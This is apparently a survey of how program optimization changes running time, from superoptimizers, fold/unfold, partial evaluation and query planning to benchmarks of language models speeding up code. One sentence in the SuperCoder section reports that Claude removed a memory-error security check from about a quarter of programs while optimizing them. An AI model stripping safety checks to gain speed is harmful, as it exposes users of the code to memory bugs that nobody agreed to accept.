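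Massalin's search reached sequences of about 12 instructions after several hours, using a small subset of the processor's instructions. Going further is hard because each extra instruction multiplies the number of candidates. Bansal and Aiken (2006), in *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers*, counted the possibilities for nearly the full instruction set of an ordinary PC processor:

| Instructions in the sequence | All candidates | After removing duplicates and wasteful instructions |
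|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,453 | 644 |
| 2 | 29 million | 1.2 million |
| 3 | 162 billion | 3.1 billion |

Their program generated and tested about 500,000 candidates a second, so the 3.1 billion took under two hours. If the number of candidates kept growing at the same rate, sequences of four instructions would take about six months on one processor, and sequences of five more than a thousand years.

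Bansal and Aiken made the method practical for everyday compiling by doing the search in advance. They collected short sequences from existing programs and ran each one on two random machine states to obtain a fingerprint of its results. Any candidate with the same fingerprint was a possible replacement. After further tests, a SAT solver, software that determines whether a logical formula can be true, checked whether any input would make the two sequences differ. This proof was necessary because some pairs passed all the tests but still differed, although Massalin had not found any such errors. The proven replacements went into a database that made it possible to optimize a whole program in under two seconds.

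On small routines that process arrays, the replacements gave speedups of 1.7 to 10 times over GCC, partly by using vector instructions that GCC had not used. The speedup was only 1–5% on full programs from a SPEC suite, and below 1% on programs compiled with Intel's compiler.

*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, a system that starts with one sequence and repeatedly makes random changes to it, instead of trying every candidate. STOKE gives each version a score that combines its estimated running time with the number of output bits it gets wrong on the tests, where lower is better. It always accepts a change that lowers the score. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts one that raises the score, with a lower probability for a larger increase. A formal proof then confirms that the best candidate is correct.

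STOKE's main success was a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. GCC's best version split one large multiplication into four smaller ones. STOKE found an 11-instruction version that uses a single wide multiplication. It ran 1.6 times faster than GCC's code and slightly faster than the version experts had written by hand. *Scaling up Superoptimization* (Phothilimthana, Thakur and colleagues, 2016) describes a later system that combines several kinds of search and produced code fragments up to 82% faster than GCC's.

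### Souper and whole programs

Souper, a superoptimizer for LLVM, provides the most direct test of whether these methods help complete programs. For each integer that a program computes, it collects the instructions that lead to that value. It then uses a solver to search for a more efficient way to get the same result, trying a constant first, then one instruction, then two. The solver finds a candidate that works for a few inputs and checks it on all of them. If the check fails, the solver rules out that candidate and tries again. More recent versions enumerate candidates instead, and *PrediPrune* (2025) reports from a few to several hundred for each piece of code.

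In *Souper*, Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues (2017) ran their superoptimizer on the 12 integer programs in SPEC 2006. It made 2,212 replacements out of about three million opportunities. Five programs became slightly faster and seven slightly slower, and the overall score, where higher is better, fell from 36.3 to 36.0. They had expected no slowdown and suspected that the changes had interfered with LLVM's later passes. The trial was limited because Souper only replaced values with constants in it.

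The search is also slow. Compiling LLVM and Clang took 13 minutes without Souper and 88 minutes with it, but only 14 minutes when Souper could reuse stored results from earlier searches. Souper has been more useful as a source of ideas for compiler developers. Sasnauskas and colleagues added 40 of its suggestions to Microsoft's C++ compiler by hand, which made a build of Windows 10 about 0.02% smaller.

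### AlphaDev's sorting routines

Google DeepMind applied machine learning to the same kind of search in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023). Its system, AlphaDev, treats writing machine code as a game. Each move adds one instruction, and the score depends on whether the program sorts correctly and how fast it is. A neural network learns from earlier games which moves are promising.

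AlphaDev searched for routines that sort three, four or five items. Its routine for three items has 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version, and its routine for five has 42, compared with 46. For four items, it matched the human version at 28. A brute-force search through about 10³² programs, with shortcuts to skip most of them, confirmed that 17 is the minimum for three items. That search took more than three days, and Mankowitz and colleagues considered the same check infeasible for four items.

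It is less clear how much of this required a neural network. A STOKE-style random search that started from a nearly optimal program matched AlphaDev on all three routines with less computation. AlphaDev did better when the random search started from scratch, and on routines that also had to handle shorter lists.

LLVM's standard C++ library adopted the new routines. Sorting became up to 70% faster for lists of five items, but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. The gain shrinks because a large sort calls the small routines a number of times roughly proportional to n, while its total work grows as n log n. The time is approximately

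T(n) = a·n·log₂ n + b·n,

and AlphaDev reduced only b. As n grows, the first term makes up more and more of the total, so the speedup falls toward nothing. An asymptotic speedup does the opposite.

### Why searching short code rarely changes growth rates

A sequence of k instructions without a loop executes at most k instructions each time it runs, however large the program's input is. Any useful replacement has at least one instruction, so if all instructions take about the same time, it can be at most k times faster, or 13 times faster at Massalin's limit of 13 instructions. Some instructions take longer than others, which raises the maximum speedup, but it still does not depend on the size of the input. If the sequence is inside a loop, the loop runs as many times as before. The same limit on speedup applies to language models that rewrite assembly code without changing its loops.

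A short replacement can still have a large indirect effect. If Souper proves that the condition guarding a loop is always false, LLVM can delete the loop. Souper's designers focused on constants partly for this reason, but the SPEC results suggest that such cases are rare in well-tuned programs.

A superoptimizer could also take a whole loop as its input and look for a short formula to replace it. Testing the candidates would be easy, since a test only compares outputs, but proving that a formula is equivalent to the loop is hard. Souper can prove that three common ways of counting the 1 bits in a number are equivalent. A fourth way uses a loop, which Souper could handle only by writing out every repetition. That requires a fixed limit on the number of repetitions, and a loop with such a limit has no growth rate to improve. Sasnauskas and colleagues note that STOKE can handle some loops with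 the help of a separate proof tool. But most asymptotically faster algorithms contain loops of their own and are much longer than a dozen instructions, so an exhaustive search could not find them.

### Superoptimizers for neural networks

Tensor superoptimizers work with larger building blocks. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. A neural network is largely a series of operations on tensors, such as matrix multiplications. Each operation runs on a graphics processor as a kernel, a small routine that programmers have usually tuned by hand.

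TASO, an early system of this type, replaces groups of operations with algebraically equivalent ones, but it can only use existing kernels. *Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that also designs new kernels. It searches for ways to divide the work across the whole processor, across groups of threads and within single threads. It tests each result on random inputs, using arithmetic on a finite set of integers to avoid rounding errors. For the restricted class of programs that Mirage accepts, running more tests can make the chance of an undetected error as small as desired.

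Mirage's programs ran 1.1 to 2.9 times faster than those of existing systems. In one example, a language model rescales a set of numbers by division and then multiplies them by a matrix. Existing systems used two kernels and stored the intermediate result in the graphics processor's main memory. Mirage moved the division after the multiplication, which let a single kernel do both. The single kernel was 1.9 times faster on one Nvidia chip and 1.6 times faster on a newer one. The speedup is a constant factor because the matrix multiplication still takes as many operations as before, and the time saved comes from less memory traffic and fewer kernel launches.

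A tool that regroups algebraic operations can sometimes achieve an asymptotic speedup over a badly written program. Let A and B be n-by-n matrices and x a list of n numbers. Computing (AB)x by the schoolbook method takes about 2n³ operations, because it multiplies the two matrices first. Computing A(Bx) gives the same answer, apart from rounding, in about 4n² operations. At n = 4,096 that is about 2,000 times less work, and the ratio grows with n. Mirage's largest speedup was 2.9 times, which suggests that widely used networks contain few mistakes of this kind.

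Mirage also rediscovered FlashAttention, a human-designed method for the step in which a language model compares each word of a text with the others. The number of comparisons still grows with the square of the text's length, but FlashAttention never stores the full table, so the extra memory it needs grows only in proportion to the length.

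## Which program-transformation methods change how running time grows?

Program-transformation systems use rewriting rules to restructure the loops and recursive functions that superoptimizers do not change. The most general method, fold/unfold, can turn an exponential-time program into a linear-time one, but usually only after a person has supplied the key idea. Most fully automatic methods either give constant-factor speedups or work only on a narrow class of programs. Database query planning, one of the narrow methods, is by far the most widely used.

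### Fold/unfold and the Fibonacci example

Rod Burstall and John Darlington published the fold/unfold rules in 1977. A program in their system is a set of equations that define functions, and the rules derive new equations from existing ones:

- Define: add an equation for a new function.
- Instantiate: replace a variable with a particular case, such as 0 or n + 1.
- Unfold: replace a function call with the function's definition.
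- Fold: replace an expression that matches a definition with a call to that function.
- Abstract: give a name to part of an expression.
- Apply a law: use a known identity, such as x + y = y + x.

The standard example computes Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two:

f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1, f(n + 2) = f(n + 1) + f(n).

If a computer follows these equations literally, it does the same work many times. To find f(30), it calls f(29) and f(28), and f(29) then calls f(28) again. The number of calls is C(n) = 1 + C(n − 1) + C(n − 2), with C(0) = C(1) = 1, so f(30) takes 2,692,537 calls. Increasing n by 1 multiplies the number of calls by about 1.6.

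Jones, Gomard and Sestoft (1993), in *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation*, derive a much faster program. In outline:

1. Define a function that returns two neighboring Fibonacci numbers: g(n) = (f(n + 1), f(n)).
2. Instantiate n to 0, which gives g(0) = (f(1), f(0)) = (1, 0).
3. Instantiate n to n + 1, which gives g(n + 1) = (f(n + 2), f(n + 1)). Unfolding f(n + 2) turns this into (f(n + 1) + f(n), f(n + 1)).
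4. Abstract the two repeated values as u and v. Now g(n + 1) = (u + v, u), where (u, v) = (f(n + 1), f(n)).
5. Fold. The last pair matches the definition of g(n), so g(n + 1) = (u + v, u), where (u, v) = g(n).

The second number in g(n) is f(n). Computing g(30) takes one call for each value of n from 30 down to 0, and 30 additions. Running time falls from exponential to linear if each addition counts as one step.

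A person supplies step 1, which researchers call a "eureka" step. The original program contains no pairs, but once somebody has defined g, the remaining steps are almost mechanical. Jones and colleagues knew of nobody who had automated the full method. Researchers have found systematic ways to derive some kinds of eureka definition, but not all.

The fold/unfold rules often give only a constant-factor speedup. For example, a program that joins two lists and then appends a third to the result copies the first list twice. Fold/unfold can derive a version that copies it once. Careless folding can also produce a program that never finishes. Given f(x) = x + 1, folding the right-hand side into a call to f produces f(x) = f(x).

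### What fold/unfold cannot reach

Zhu (1994), in *How powerful are folding/unfolding transformations?*, proved that the rules can reduce a program's depth of recursion by at most a constant factor. The depth is the length of the longest chain of calls in which each call waits for the next. Eureka definitions do not get around this limit, provided that they only define new functions. (If they could redefine existing ones, a person could simply add the fast program and delete the slow one.)

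The Fibonacci speedup is consistent with the theorem because the slow and fast programs have roughly the same call depth. The slow program makes millions of calls, but its chains of calls are only about 30 long. On a machine with unlimited parallel processors, both programs would take linear time.

By the theorem, fold/unfold cannot derive binary search of a sorted table from linear search. Linear search checks the items one by one, so its depth is proportional to n, while binary search halves the remaining range each time and has a depth of about log₂ n. For the same reason, fold/unfold cannot derive merge sort from insertion sort, or the method that computes f(n) in about log₂ n steps using formulas that double n.

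The possible speedup also depends on how the programmer wrote the original program. Zhu gives two versions of bubble sort. One directly translates two nested loops and has a depth of about n², so it cannot be transformed into a sort faster than n². The other repeatedly removes the smallest item, and its depth is only n if each removal counts as one step.

### Partial evaluation

Partial evaluation, which needs no eureka step, takes a program and some of its inputs, computes everything that depends only on those inputs, and produces a specialized program for the rest. For example, a general program for computing xⁿ might repeatedly test whether n is zero or even. Specialized to n = 5, it becomes x·(x²)², with no tests left.

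Let s be the static input, which the specializer receives, and d the dynamic input, which arrives later. The speedup is the original program's running time on s and d divided by the specialized program's running time on d. Jones and colleagues show that for each fixed s, this ratio stays below some finite bound however large d becomes. Researchers in this field call this a "linear" speedup, because the old running time is at most a fixed multiple of the new one. Their "linear" speedups are therefore constant-factor speedups, and their "superlinear" speedups are asymptotic.

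The proof uses the fact that the specializer itself has to finish. The steps of an ordinary run are either static, depending only on s, or dynamic. The specializer does the static steps in advance and leaves the dynamic ones for the specialized program. Suppose the specializer finishes in K steps. An ordinary run then cannot contain K static steps in a row, because the specializer would have had to do them all too. At most K − 1 static steps come before each dynamic step, so

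speedup = (static steps + dynamic steps) / dynamic steps ≤ K.

K depends on the program and on s, but not on d.

Actual speedups are usually far below this bound. Three test programs ran 1.7, 2.7 and 6.8 times faster after specialization. A ray tracer, which draws a scene by following rays of light, ran 8 to 12 times faster when specialized to one scene.

The theorem covers a simple language and a specializer whose only optimization is to run computations with known inputs ahead of time. Jones and colleagues note that asymptotic speedups become possible if the specializer also stores results for reuse, discards unneeded work or merges repeated expressions.

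The simplest way to find a pattern of m characters in a text of n characters is to try the pattern at each position in turn, which takes up to about m·n steps. Specializing a program that does this to a fixed pattern does not change the growth rate, because the specialized program still goes back and rereads the text after a mismatch.

Charles Consel and Olivier Danvy first rewrote the matcher by hand so that it kept track of the characters that had already matched. Those characters are the same as the start of the pattern, so the specializer could work out in advance how far to move the pattern after each possible mismatch. The specialized matcher takes about n steps and works like the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, published in 1977. For a pattern of 999 a's followed by a b and a text of a million a's, the simple matcher makes about a billion comparisons and the specialized one makes about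 two million.

The theorem still holds, because the speedup for any fixed pattern is at most roughly m, the pattern's length. If the pattern grows along with the text, the speedup grows without limit, but the specializer must run again for each new pattern. Knuth–Morris–Pratt prepares each pattern in about m steps, which Jones and colleagues say is generally faster than partial evaluation. The specializer also depended on Consel and Danvy's rewrite, which specified what information to track.

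### Supercompilation and distillation

Valentin Turchin developed supercompilation in the Soviet Union in the 1970s. A supercompiler simulates a program on unknown inputs and records what each test reveals about them. When it reaches an expression it has already processed, it folds back to the earlier one, which keeps the new program finite. These records let it derive the fast string matcher from the simple one without the hand rewrite. It can also merge the two passes in the list-joining example.

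These are still constant-factor speedups for a fixed program and pattern. Jones (2012), in *Superlinear speedup (Work in Progress)*, wrote that published transformations with asymptotic speedups had long seemed to need a eureka step, in which someone recognized a property such as associativity or a repeated subproblem. Fully automatic transformations, including supercompilation, had given only constant factors.

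Geoff Hamilton's distillation, which dates from 2007, gives some programs asymptotic speedups that partial evaluation and supercompilation cannot. *Distillation with labelled transition systems* (Hamilton and Jones, 2012) explains how. A supercompiler looks for repetition by comparing expressions as they stand, whereas distillation compares them after transforming them, so it can detect that two expressions do the same work even if they look different.

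The standard test is a simple program that reverses a list by reversing everything after the first item and then attaching the first item to the end. Reaching the end means walking along the whole reversed part, so n items take about n(n − 1)/2 steps, or 499,500 for a list of 1,000. Distillation adds an extra variable without a person having to suggest it. The resulting program keeps the reversed part in that variable and puts each new item at the front, which takes about 1,000 steps for the same list.

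Jones reported that distillation had also made the exponential Fibonacci program linear. In *The Next 700 Program Transformers* (2021), however, Hamilton states that supercompilation speeds programs up by at most a constant factor, and distillation by at most a factor proportional to n. Exponential speedups also require merging repeated expressions, as in step 4 of the Fibonacci derivation.

Distillation has not become part of mainstream compilers. It is a complex method for functional languages, and Jones said in 2012 that it was not yet clear which programs it could speed up by so much. A simpler method may achieve some of the same gains. Jones and Hamilton looked for a core of distillation that would work on ordinary loops, and their most natural example was 1! + 2! + … + n!. Computing each factorial from scratch takes about n²/2 multiplications, while multiplying the previous factorial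 by the next number takes about n.

### Automatic methods for narrow classes of program

Other methods more reliably reduce how fast running time grows because they handle only programs with a particular structure. The bounds below are for typical examples and leave out constant factors.

| Method | Programs it handles | Example | Before | After | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differencing | Programs built from operations on sets | Keeping a count through n insertions | n² | n | Research systems, with special cases in compilers and databases |
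| Self-adjusting computation | Programs that run again after small input changes | Sorting again after adding one item | n log n | log n | Specialist libraries |
| Reduction simplification | Sums, minimums and similar totals in regular nested loops | Predicting how RNA folds | n⁴ | n³ | Research compilers |
| KIDS | Problems with a formal specification | Sorting | n! or more | n log n | Mainly its developers' own projects |
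| Query planning | Database queries | Matching the rows of two tables | n² | n | Nearly every relational database |

Robert Paige and Shaye Koenig described finite differencing for programs in 1982. The name comes from an old way of making mathematical tables. To list the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, one can add 3, 5 and 7 instead of multiplying each time. Their method similarly stores the value of an expression that is slow to compute and updates it whenever one of its inputs changes.

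Suppose a program adds items to a set one at a time and, after each addition, counts how many items pass some test. Recounting takes n(n + 1)/2 tests over n additions, or about 5 billion for 100,000 items. Finite differencing changes the program to test only each new item and add 1 to a stored count if it passes, which takes 100,000 tests. Compilers use a limited version called strength reduction, which replaces a multiplication in a loop with repeated addition and gives only a constant-factor speedup. Many databases can update stored query results incrementally in the same way.

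Self-adjusting computation records which parts of a program's run used which data, then reruns only the affected parts when the data changes. Umut Acar, Guy Blelloch and Robert Harper introduced an early form in 2002. They showed that a version of quicksort could update its result in about log n steps on average after a list of n items gained one more. For a million items, that is on the order of 20 steps, compared with 20 million to sort the list again.

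The speedup is relative to running the program again, and the first run is slower because of the record-keeping. Programmers could already get the log n update by storing the items in a search tree, but self-adjusting computation gets it from an ordinary sorting program with comparatively small changes. The trading firm Jane Street publishes Incremental, a library based on this approach in which programmers specify the data that may change.

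### Simplifying reductions in nested loops

A reduction combines many values into one using an operation such as addition or maximum, whose result doesn't depend on the order or grouping of the values. In 2006 Gautam and Rajopadhye published a method for speeding up reductions in "polyhedral" programs, which are nested loops whose limits and array positions are simple linear expressions, such as i − j or 2i + 1. A compiler can therefore treat the steps of these loops as points in a geometric shape.

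For example, a program might compute running totals of N numbers by adding up the first i numbers separately for every i. The steps (i, j) with j ≤ i form a triangle of about N²/2 points. Each total repeats all the additions in the previous total and needs only one new one. If the compiler shifts a copy of the triangle by one step in i, the overlap between the copy and the original is therefore repeated work. Removing the overlap leaves one edge of N points, so the new program computes each total by adding one number to the previous total. For a million numbers, the number of additions falls from about 500 billion to a million.

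For a higher-dimensional shape, the compiler can apply the same step again and again, lowering the exponent of the running time by one each time, until no repeated work is left to remove. It can choose among infinitely many shifts, but these fall into a finite number of groups, and all the shifts in a group leave the same parts of the shape. The compiler therefore needs to try only one shift from each group, which means 12 shifts in one three-dimensional example.

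Some shifts require an operation that undoes the original one. A program can also compute running totals backward, by starting with the full sum and subtracting one number at a time, but it cannot do this with maximums, because removing the largest number from a list does not reveal the second largest. Narmour, Yuki and Rajopadhye (2023), in *Maximal Simplification of Polyhedral Reductions*, solved this by splitting the shape into pieces. One of their examples finds the maximum of items i to 2i for every i up to N. For i between N/2 and N, every such range contains position N, so the program can combine two running maximums that start at N, one going down to i and the other going up to 2i. For smaller i, the same problem remains at half the size. The total work is proportional to N + N/2 + N/4 + …, which is less than 2N, instead of N².

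In real programs, a later input often depends on an earlier total. Going forward is then safe, but going backward would require the final total before the program could compute it. *Simplifying Dependent Reductions in the Polyhedral Model* (Yang, Atkinson and Carbin, 2020) extended the method to choose a safe direction. In tests on 11 statistical inference programs, the extended method reached the best possible growth rate for the reductions in all of them. In 10 of the programs, the improvement was at least a factor of N, the number of data points or words, which is typically between 10,000 and a million in real applications. Measured speedups ranged from 1.1 times to more than a million times, with a median of 37.

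Those results are relative to the mathematical formulas the researchers used as input. Programmers who implement such algorithms normally remove the repeated work by hand, so much of the benefit is saving that effort and avoiding mistakes.

In *Simplification of Polyhedral Reductions in Practice*, Narmour, Yuki and colleagues (2024) present the first complete version of this simplification that runs without human guidance. They applied it to a standard method for predicting how an RNA molecule folds by finding the arrangement with the lowest energy. One part of the calculation takes about N⁴ steps for a molecule of N bases, because it compares every pair of positions with every pair inside it. The compiler found four ways to do this part in N³ steps, all of which avoid re-examining the same inner pairs for each outer pair.

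Lyngsø and colleagues had published one of the four algorithms in 1999. The other three were new, but their growth rate was no better. All four are asymptotically faster than the given program, but they only match the best algorithm people had already found with this approach.

Reduction simplification remains a research technique. GCC and LLVM have optional polyhedral passes, but these mainly rearrange loops to use the cache and parallel hardware better.

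### KIDS and algorithm schemes

KIDS, which Douglas Smith developed at the Kestrel Institute and described in 1990, starts from a formal statement of a problem instead of a working program. The user also supplies laws about the concepts in the statement and chooses a general scheme, such as divide and conquer. KIDS fills in the details by automated reasoning. The user can then select parts of the result to improve further, with methods such as finite differencing and partial evaluation.

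A specification of sorting requires the output to contain the same items as the input, in increasing order. Run literally as a program, it would try up to n! orders of n items, or 3,628,800 for 10 items. If the user chooses a divide-and-conquer design that splits the list in half, the system can derive that the sorted halves must be merged. The result is merge sort, which takes at most 25 comparisons for 10 items.

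Zhu's theorem does not rule this out, because the scheme supplies the halving step, which the fold/unfold rules cannot introduce into insertion sort. But a person chose the scheme, so KIDS is only partly automatic. Smith and colleagues used it to derive dozens of algorithms, including some for scheduling transport. Few programmers have the expertise to write the specifications and laws, which probably explains why KIDS did not spread further.

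### Database query planners

A query in SQL, the standard database language, describes the results a user wants, and the database's query planner chooses how to find them. Patricia Selinger and colleagues at IBM described the classic planner design in 1979, and most relational databases still use some form of it.

Suppose a query matches a million orders with a million customers. Checking every order against every customer would take 10¹² comparisons. The planner can instead have the database put the customers in a hash table, which finds a customer by number in roughly constant time, and look up each order's customer once. That takes about two million steps. If the user wants only one customer and the database has a sorted index, the planner can replace a scan of a million rows with about 20 comparisons.

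Planners also change the order of operations. Combining tables A and B and then adding C gives the same rows as combining B and C first, but one order may create a far larger intermediate result. Discarding unwanted rows before combining tables is usually faster. The planner uses laws like these to generate many equivalent plans, estimates how much work each requires and picks the one that requires the least.

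Viktor Leis and colleagues found in 2015 that several leading databases often misestimated the size of intermediate results by large factors. An underestimate can lead the query planner to choose a plan that compares every pair of rows when a hash table would be much faster. The planner therefore may not choose the plan with the best growth rate, even among those it considers.

### The laws behind the speedups

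All the methods for narrow classes of programs rely on laws or rules that people supplied in advance. Running totals rely on being able to group additions in any way. Query planners use the laws of relational algebra, and finite differencing uses an update rule for each type of expression. The software finds where a law applies and determines whether using it reduces the work.

Applying a single algebraic law can change the growth rate. Narmour and colleagues used their compiler to optimize a program that sums each row of AB, the product of two N-by-N matrices. The distributive law allows the compiler to sum each row of B and then multiply A by the list of sums, which reduces the work from about N³ steps to N². Computing A(Bx) instead of (AB)x gives the same saving. Huang and Abraham had worked out by hand in 1984 how to detect hardware errors during matrix multiplication by comparing these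 sums with the row sums of the finished product.

People already know the laws, so they have often found the resulting algorithms too. The string matcher, the RNA method and the error check all reproduced earlier human work. Database queries can run much slower when the planner lacks a useful algorithm. To find every group of three mutual friends in a table of m friendships, traditional planners combine two copies of the table and then check the third friendship. In the worst case, the intermediate result has about m² rows, whatever the order. In 2012 Hung Ngo, Ely Porat, Christopher Ré and Atri Rudra published a general method that handles all the tables together and takes about m^1.5 steps for this query. For a million friendships, this reduces the number of steps from about a trillion to a billion. Rearranging two-table operations could not produce this method, but some newer databases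 include such methods as an option.

Reduction simplification has a similar limit on matrix multiplication itself. The schoolbook method calculates n³ products of one entry from A and one from B. Each product contributes to only one entry of the result, so the compiler has no repeated sums to share and leaves the method cubic. Strassen's algorithm gets below n³ by multiplying sums and differences of entries, with an identity that uses seven products instead of eight, but finding such identities requires a different kind of search.

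## Do language models find better algorithms when asked to speed up code?

Language models often replace a slow algorithm with a known faster one, mainly in code whose author paid little attention to speed. In well-tuned libraries, they have mostly found constant-factor speedups. They learned from textbooks and huge amounts of existing code, so they do not need a person to supply a law or a eureka definition for each program. Most experiments report a speedup without checking whether it grows with input size, so they provide little direct evidence about asymptotic speedups.

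### How researchers test a model

In the usual experiment, researchers give a model a slow program, a set of tests and a way to time the code. The model writes a new version. If the new version passes the tests, its speedup is the old running time divided by the new one. A version that fails usually counts as no speedup. In many newer experiments, the model is an agent that can run the code, find which parts take longest and revise its changes many times before submitting.

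Suppose a program checks whether a list of n numbers contains duplicates by comparing every pair, which takes about n²/2 steps. One model rewrites the same loops in a compiled language, making each step 50 times faster. Another model puts the numbers in a hash table, which takes n steps, each ten times slower than an original comparison.

| List length | Speedup from compiled loops | Speedup from hash table |
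|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 500 |
| 1 million | 50 | 50,000 |

A benchmark that timed only lists of 1,000 numbers would give both models the same score. On lists of 100, the compiled loops would look ten times better. Timing each version at three or four sizes would distinguish them.

BigO(Bench), which researchers at Meta published in 2025, tests growth rates. Its software runs a program on larger and larger inputs and finds the growth rate that best fits the timings. However, models must write a program with a specified growth rate rather than speed up an existing one. The reasoning models of the time were much better at writing correct programs than at achieving the specified growth rates.

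### Numerical code

AlgoTune is a benchmark of 154 tasks from mathematics, physics and computer science, such as compressing a file or factoring an integer. The reference programs use popular libraries such as SciPy. According to Epoch AI, a model edits, runs and times its code within a fixed budget for each task and is scored on its fastest correct version.

The leaderboard for *AlgoTune: Can Language Models Speed Up General-Purpose Numerical Programs?* gives o4-mini, a 2025 model, a score of 1.72. GPT-5.2 has the highest score, 2.05, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, has 2.02. If each of the 154 tasks originally took one second, a score of 2.05 would mean that the total time fell from 154 seconds to 75.

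This kind of average, the harmonic mean, gives little credit for large speedups. A model that made half the tasks a thousand times faster and the other half no faster would score only 2.0. The best speedup that any listed model achieved varies enormously between tasks:

| Best speedup by any model | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| No correct solution | 1 |
| Below 1.1 | 19 |
| 1.1 to 2 | 23 |
| 2 to 10 | 41 |
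| 10 to 100 | 38 |
| 100 or more | 32 |

The smallest speedups were mostly on tasks where the reference program probably spends nearly all its time in well-tuned compiled code. No model sped up SHA-256, a standard file-fingerprinting algorithm, and the best speedup for matrix multiplication was 1.68x.

The largest speedup, 3,084-fold, is for a simulation of an epidemic. Such simulations advance in many small steps, and SciPy's usual solver runs Python code at each one. Compiled code and larger steps would both make the simulation much faster, but only by a constant factor.

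Some of the other large speedups are probably asymptotic. One task is two-dimensional convolution, which slides a filter across an image and adds up products at each position. For an n-by-n image and a filter of similar size, the direct method takes about n⁴ multiplications, while a method based on the fast Fourier transform (FFT) takes about n² log n steps. The best model made this task 206 times faster. On a separate convolution task whose reference program already uses the FFT, the best speedup was 1.02. The models most likely added the FFT where it was missing, which would be an asymptotic speedup over the given program, achieved with an algorithm from 1965.

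The 2025 AlgoTune paper concluded that models preferred surface-level optimizations and did not discover new algorithms. Some of the speedups could still be asymptotic, because replacing one library call with another can change how running time grows with problem size. Each AlgoTune task includes a function that generates problems of any chosen size, so it would be fairly easy to check which speedups grow with problem size, but the leaderboard shows only one speedup for each model on each task.

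### Mature software libraries

Other benchmarks compare models with the programmers who maintain widely used software. *SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) collected 498 changes that had made nine Python libraries faster. For each change, the model gets the library as it was before the change and a program that runs slowly on it. The score is the model's speedup divided by the programmer's, so a model that achieves a 1.2-fold speedup where the programmer achieved a 5-fold speedup scores 0.24.

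Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average in the original tests, at 0.225. By June 2026, MiniMax's M3 model had reached 0.348, according to LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency*.

These averages make the models look worse than they typically were, because the harmonic mean gives so much weight to the worst results. GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of tasks but scored only 0.148 overall. A model that matched the expert on 497 tasks and got the minimum of 0.001 on the last one would score 0.33. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the worst ten tasks account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in a model's score.

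Ma and colleagues found that models and experts also made different kinds of changes. Models tended to store results for reuse or add shortcuts for special cases, while experts more often reduced the work for each item of data or moved a loop from Python into compiled code. In one task from the data-analysis library pandas, the expert avoided a slow conversion and made the program 20.5 times faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut for data with no missing values, which made the program 2.3 times faster. Models also often missed the functions that experts improved: more than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the model never edited.

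Reducing the work per item speeds up code only by a constant factor, so even the experts probably changed the growth rate of the running time in only a minority of tasks. Their average speedup was 2.64 times. The largest was 249,000 times, which suggests that at least one library did a lot of unnecessary work.

*FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a more typical improvement. Its benchmark contains 451 performance problems from Python packages, including the astronomy package Astropy. A contributor noticed that Astropy took up to 14 times longer to create certain coordinate objects than similar ones, partly because it kept rechecking the same data. There was no better algorithm to find, but removing redundant checks and making others faster sped up the creation of these objects by a factor of two to five, and the calculations that used them by about 15%.

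*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach with 102 tasks from ten codebases. An attempt succeeds if the code is correct and achieves at least 95% of the human speedup. A later update (GSO, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to succeed on 25% of tasks.

Several models together do much better than any one of them. Chen and colleagues pooled ten public sets of results for 450 tasks from GSO and SWE-fficiency. At least one of the ten matched or beat the expert's speedup on 384 tasks, and at least one improved on the original code's speed on all but one task. Picking the best of ten results afterward favors the models, but it shows that they could match most of these expert speedups by the spring of 2026.

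The expert speedups used as targets also vary between measurements. When Chen and colleagues repeated the measurements on four types of cloud machine, the expert's change met GSO's standard every time for only 39 of the 102 tasks. In SWE-Perf, a third such benchmark, the median expert change reduced running time by 0.03%, too little to measure reliably.

### Competition programs

Programming competitions leave more room for better algorithms, because many entries are correct but slow. The PIE benchmark uses 978 C++ programs written for 41 competition problems. In 2024 Alexander Shypula and colleagues, who built it, sorted a sample of one model's optimizations by hand. Roughly a third changed the algorithm and about a fifth changed the data structure, such as replacing a list with a hash table. Many of the others sped up reading input and printing output.

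Models may fail to use faster methods that they are able to implement. In *PerfCoder* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 made the PIE programs 1.96 times faster on average. The speedup rose to 4.82 times when a much smaller model, trained on pairs of slow and fast programs, first suggested what to change. GPT-5 could evidently write the faster versions, so part of the difficulty was choosing a strategy.

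Models that work on assembly code have less freedom. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models short competition programs that GCC had already optimized at its highest standard level. The assembly code averaged about 130 lines and included loops, which most earlier superoptimizers could not handle. Claude Opus 4 produced correct code for 51.5% of the programs, and its average speedup was 1.43×, counting failures as 1×. A small model trained with rewards for correct and fast code was correct on 95% and averaged 1.46×. Taking the best of eight attempts raised its speedup to 1.93×.

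Wei and colleagues also sorted Claude's changes into nine types. Among the programs that passed every test, 68% had restructured loops and 45% had simpler arithmetic. About a quarter had what they called algorithmic simplification, but this includes replacing hand-written code with a standard routine for comparing strings, which need not change how running time grows with input size. In roughly a quarter of the programs, Claude had also removed a security check that detects some memory errors. A program could have several types of change, and Wei and colleagues note that it is hard to tell which ones made the code faster.

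In one example, Claude replaced a loop with a single instruction that counts the 1 bits in a number. LLVM also has a rule for this constant-factor rewrite.

### GPU kernels and other hardware-specific code

Kernels are a popular test because they are short and easy to time, and because AI companies spend heavily on running them. KernelBench, which Anne Ouyang and colleagues published in 2025, has 250 tasks in which a model must write a faster kernel for an operation written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. At first, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than a fifth of the tasks. The evaluation organization METR soon got an average speedup of about 1.8 times on a selection of the tasks by letting models make many attempts.

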